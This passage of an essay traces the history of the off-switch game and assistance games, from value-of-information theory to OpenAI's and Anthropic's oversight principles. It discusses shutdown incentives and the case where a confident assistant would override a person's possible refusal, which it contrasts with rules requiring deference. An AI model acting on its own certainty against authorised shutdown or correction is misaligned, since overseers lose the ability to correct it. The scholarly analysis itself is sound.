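| A system should ask when the expected gain exceeds the cost | Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961, for information in general; Horvitz, 1999, for interrupting a user |
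| The unknown can be the person's utilities | Cyert and DeGroot, 1970s; Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000, for a program that asks |
| An assistant can plan under a hidden goal | Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000, for dialogue; Fern and colleagues, 2007, for assistance in general |
| A human's attempt to stop the assistant is evidence about the reward | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 |
| The assistant therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 |

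### "Go away" as evidence

The fifth claim is harder to date than it appears in the table. *System and method providing utility-based decision making about clarification dialog*, Horvitz and Paek's patent on the kind of model they used in DeepListener, lists "not now", "go away" and "get out of here" among possible refusals. When the program hears "go away", it lowers its probability that the user wants the service.

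This already uses a person's attempt to stop a machine to learn what they want. But the designers fix the utilities in advance, so a refusal can't change the utility the program assigns to an unwanted service. The program also can't prevent the user from refusing, so there was no need to ask whether it would have an incentive to.

Earlier research on shutdown had treated a human's intervention differently. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its utility function. A year later Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modelled the switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its behaviour. They gave conditions under which some learning algorithms still find the best policy for their given reward, as if nobody had interfered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that work complementary to theirs, but Orseau and Armstrong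 wanted interruptions to leave the agent's learning unaffected, while in the off-switch game the agent should take an interruption as a sign that its estimate of the reward is wrong. Treating the interruption as information was a large change from earlier work on shutdown, but a smaller one from DeepListener.

### An old theorem and a new option

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues evidently knew the underlying theorem and applied it, rather than inventing it independently. They never claimed to have discovered it, and they call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the result that the value of information is never negative, though they cite no source for that result. Their 13-entry bibliography omits Good, Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer, Horvitz, and all the work on preference elicitation. It does include the standard AI textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who is one of the paper's four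 authors, and that textbook has a section on the value of information.

A sceptic can go further and argue that anyone familiar with the earlier work could have derived the off-switch result. Suppose Chajewska and colleagues' program has finished asking questions. It expects the prenatal test to be better for the patient than no test by 0.02, on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0, and its uncertainty about that difference is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. It can order the test outright or leave her free to refuse. If she knows her own utilities, Schlaifer's 1959 formula for the EVPI gives the advantage of leaving her free:

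0.05 × [φ(0.4) − 0.4 × Φ(−0.4)] ≈ 0.05 × (0.368 − 0.4 × 0.345) ≈ 0.0115.

This is the off-switch theorem with a patient in place of the human and a test in place of the action. It requires only a formula from 1959 and a program that represents uncertainty about a person's utilities, and such programs existed by 2000.

Good's theorem also comes close to the sixth claim. An agent that never expects to lose by hearing free information has no reason to destroy a free source of it. If the person is rational, an off switch is such a source, and the assistant loses nothing it would want to keep by being bound by her decision.

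Earlier researchers had no reason to put "prevent her from refusing" on the list of actions. A designer of scheduling software could assume that the user would always be able to close the program, and a clairvoyant in decision analysis is there only to be consulted. The option matters only for a machine that might be able to remove the person's control, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from that worry. They quote Alan Turing, who suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments, and they ask what would give a machine an incentive to allow it.

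The mathematics was already known, but the application was new. It is easy to follow in hindsight, but that is only weak evidence that it was obvious beforehand. Researchers working on shutdown in 2015 had the same theorem available, yet they were trying to make agents indifferent to being shut down.

### Human error as a variable

The first off-switch theorem assumes a rational human. The formula for an error-prone human is more plausibly original, because it isn't an expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

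Earlier work on dialogue and elicitation already allowed for noisy answers, but there the system chooses after hearing the answer, so a bad enough answer has no value but does no harm. In the off-switch game the person decides, so deferring to someone with poor enough judgement is worse than not deferring. A designer can use the formula to ask how good a person's judgement has to be before an assistant should defer, and how that changes as the assistant becomes more confident.

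Economists had studied for decades a similar question, whether a head office should delegate to a better-informed manager. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this work, comparing the human to a company and the assistant to an employee. The main difference they see is that an employee has personal interests, whereas an artificial agent has only the objective that people give it. They attribute the problem with artificial agents to the fact that nobody can specify in advance a reward that is right in every situation, and they compare this to incomplete contracts in economics, which cannot provide for every contingency.

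### Modelling the human as a player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a cooperative objective, in which the assistant works towards the user's hidden goal, and they credit Fern and colleagues with this kind of objective. They write that the primary difference in their own work is "that we model the human game-theoretically", and that they examine what happens as the human's policy changes.

Treating the human as a player changes very little in the off-switch game itself, because her best choice does not depend on what the assistant believes or why it asked. Replacing her with a fixed rule, as Fern and colleagues do with their user, gives the same theorem.

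In an assistance game, the human chooses how likely each answer is in each state, whereas a value-of-information calculation takes those probabilities as an input. This difference matters more when the human can gain by behaving differently because the assistant is watching.

In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which the human does not yet know what she likes. Each time, she tells the assistant which of several options to pick, then finds out how good it was. He proves that the pair can learn efficiently if she uses her instructions purely as a code. Suppose Alice is trying out two restaurants. She might say "the first" to report that last night's meal was good and "the second" to report that it was bad, whichever restaurant it came from. An assistant that knows the code learns from every meal and can choose well for her, but one that takes her words as orders will keep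 booking the wrong restaurant. He finds that a mismatch between her code and the assistant's reading of it can make the result arbitrarily bad.

None of the dialogue or elicitation systems could represent this, because their designers decided in advance what each answer would mean. But there were precedents in economics and philosophy. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's economic theory of teams, published as a book in 1972, covers players who share a payoff but not their information. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis used games of common interest to explain how signals acquire their meanings. Assistance games are a special case of this older theory, in which only one player knows the payoff and the other is a machine that somebody has to design.

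It is also unclear how much researchers have used the human's strategic role in practice. Teaching added little on average in the paperclip example, and the assistant in the Minecraft game, the largest assistance game so far, trained with a fixed model of the human.

### A new foundation for AI?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell goes much further than the 2016 papers and argues that uncertainty about the objective should be a new foundation for AI research. He says the field has followed a mistaken "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

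Work on preference elicitation already treated utilities as uncertain by 2000, so assistance games did not introduce the idea. It is much more accurate to say that most AI researchers had not been using it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that much AI research does not consider uncertainty about utility, and the dialogue systems, with their fixed utilities, are a good example.

The elicitation researchers were also solving a different problem. They wanted to give a patient good advice without asking her hundreds of questions, and they had a complete list of the outcomes she might care about. Hadfield-Menell is concerned with systems that pursue the wrong objective well. One of his examples is a recommendation system that is meant to find good content but is built to maximise interactions. It ends up promoting addictive or extremist material, and better optimisation makes it worse.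 He shows that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences can cause arbitrarily large losses. That gives designers a reason to keep the objective uncertain even when they think they have written down a good one, which is a stronger recommendation than any in the elicitation papers.

"Foundation" is still a strong word for Russell's proposal, because with a fixed model of the human, an assistance game is an ordinary POMDP, which the existing theory of rational agents covers. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues more modestly call their setting "a useful generalization of the classical AI paradigm". The proposal is best read as advice about which problem engineers should pose, and it could be good advice even if the mathematics for solving that problem is old.

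### What recent work on clarification cites

If assistance games had changed how people design systems that ask questions, recent papers on clarification would probably show it. Two papers from 2026 use nearly the same formula but give conflicting evidence of such a change.

Dong and colleagues present their method as an application of classic decision theory, citing Raiffa and Schlaifer, and Howard's 1966 paper. Their other main source is the rational speech act tradition. They cite no paper on assistance games, though they probably knew of them. They take their flight data from Lin and colleagues, who include Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of assistance games, and one of Dong's coauthors, Andreea Bobu, wrote a 2025 paper with Hadfield-Menell on inferring goals from dialogue. Apparently they could build a system that decides when to ask without needing the theory of assistance games.

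*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the paper that introduced REVOIR, draws on both traditions. Its definition of the problem comes from assistance games, while its rule for choosing between asking and acting comes from Howard and from Raiffa and Schlaifer. An appendix proves that, with enough candidate actions, a free question never lowers the expected reward. It builds on a result credited to Howard, and it assumes, much as Good did, that a question changes only what the assistant knows. (Hosiasson had published a version 35 years before Howard, so citations are a poor guide to who thought of something first.)

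REVOIR's design draws on assistance games, in which anything the user does after the assistant acts can carry information about what the user wants. REVOIR therefore counts a possible correction as a benefit of acting now. Much of the earlier research on clarification had assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers.

Assistance games had only a limited influence on REVOIR, though. REVOIR uses a fixed model of the user, so its calculation does not include a strategic human. The paper cites the original 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but not the off-switch game, and its method does not need an incentive to preserve oversight. Two papers are far too few to show what the field has absorbed, but they do show that a researcher can arrive at the same rule for asking questions with or without assistance games.

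### The reasons that AI companies give

AI companies also tell their models to ask questions and accept correction. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one, OpenAI added a principle on supporting human oversight that no instruction can override. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must not hide relevant information or obstruct the correction of future models. A model that disagrees should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. OpenAI's reason is that a model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and does not take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it.

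OpenAI's rule resembles the off-switch argument but covers the case in which that argument fails. In the off-switch game, an assistant that is certain the hotel is good for Alice, and thinks she might refuse it by mistake, should book at once. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant must stop when someone entitled to stop it does so, however sure it is. The rule is a constraint for a model whose confidence may be misplaced, whereas in the off-switch game the incentive to defer comes from the model's own doubts.

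OpenAI's reasons for asking questions also differ from the formula. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the revised document's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may predict that someone would change their mind on reflection, and it can point out what they have overlooked, but it should not treat the prediction as a decision they have already made. 日本時事新聞 reports one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user who once asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight.

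An assistant that used only the value of information would not always ask. Suppose a cake its user likes is worth 5, one she regrets is worth −10, and asking lowers utility by 1. If the assistant is 95% sure she would like the cake, ordering has an expected utility of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25 and asking has 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75, so it should order. A designer could make it ask by counting the loss of her choice as a harm in itself, but the main reason for asking would then be to respect her decision rather than to gain information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a similar reason for having models follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves which instructions are good for society. It says the company values human autonomy and does not want to settle moral questions on everyone's behalf.

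Anthropic separates oversight from the model's uncertainty more explicitly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic argues that its imperfect training methods could give a model bad values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to correct it. Claude may decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent and object openly, but it should not lie or commit sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold regardless of how much Claude doubts its own judgement, because people need to be able to trust Claude without seeing all the evidence it has.

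Neither company credits assistance games when giving these reasons. Both call the behaviour they want "corrigible", the term Soares and colleagues used in their 2015 paper on shutdown. The companies' reasons are also closer to those of the theory's critics, since Carey and Yudkowsky both argued that a shutdown mechanism has to work when the assistant is confident and wrong.

The missing credit is only weak evidence that the research had no influence, because companies seldom cite research in documents like these and the people involved know each other. Pieter Abbeel listed OpenAI as one of his affiliations on the off-switch paper, and Hadfield-Menell names OpenAI among the funders of his thesis. The ideas may well have reached the company through these connections. But a company could have written the same rules without knowing the theorem, and if it had relied on the theorem, it would have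 had to explain what happens when the model stops being uncertain.
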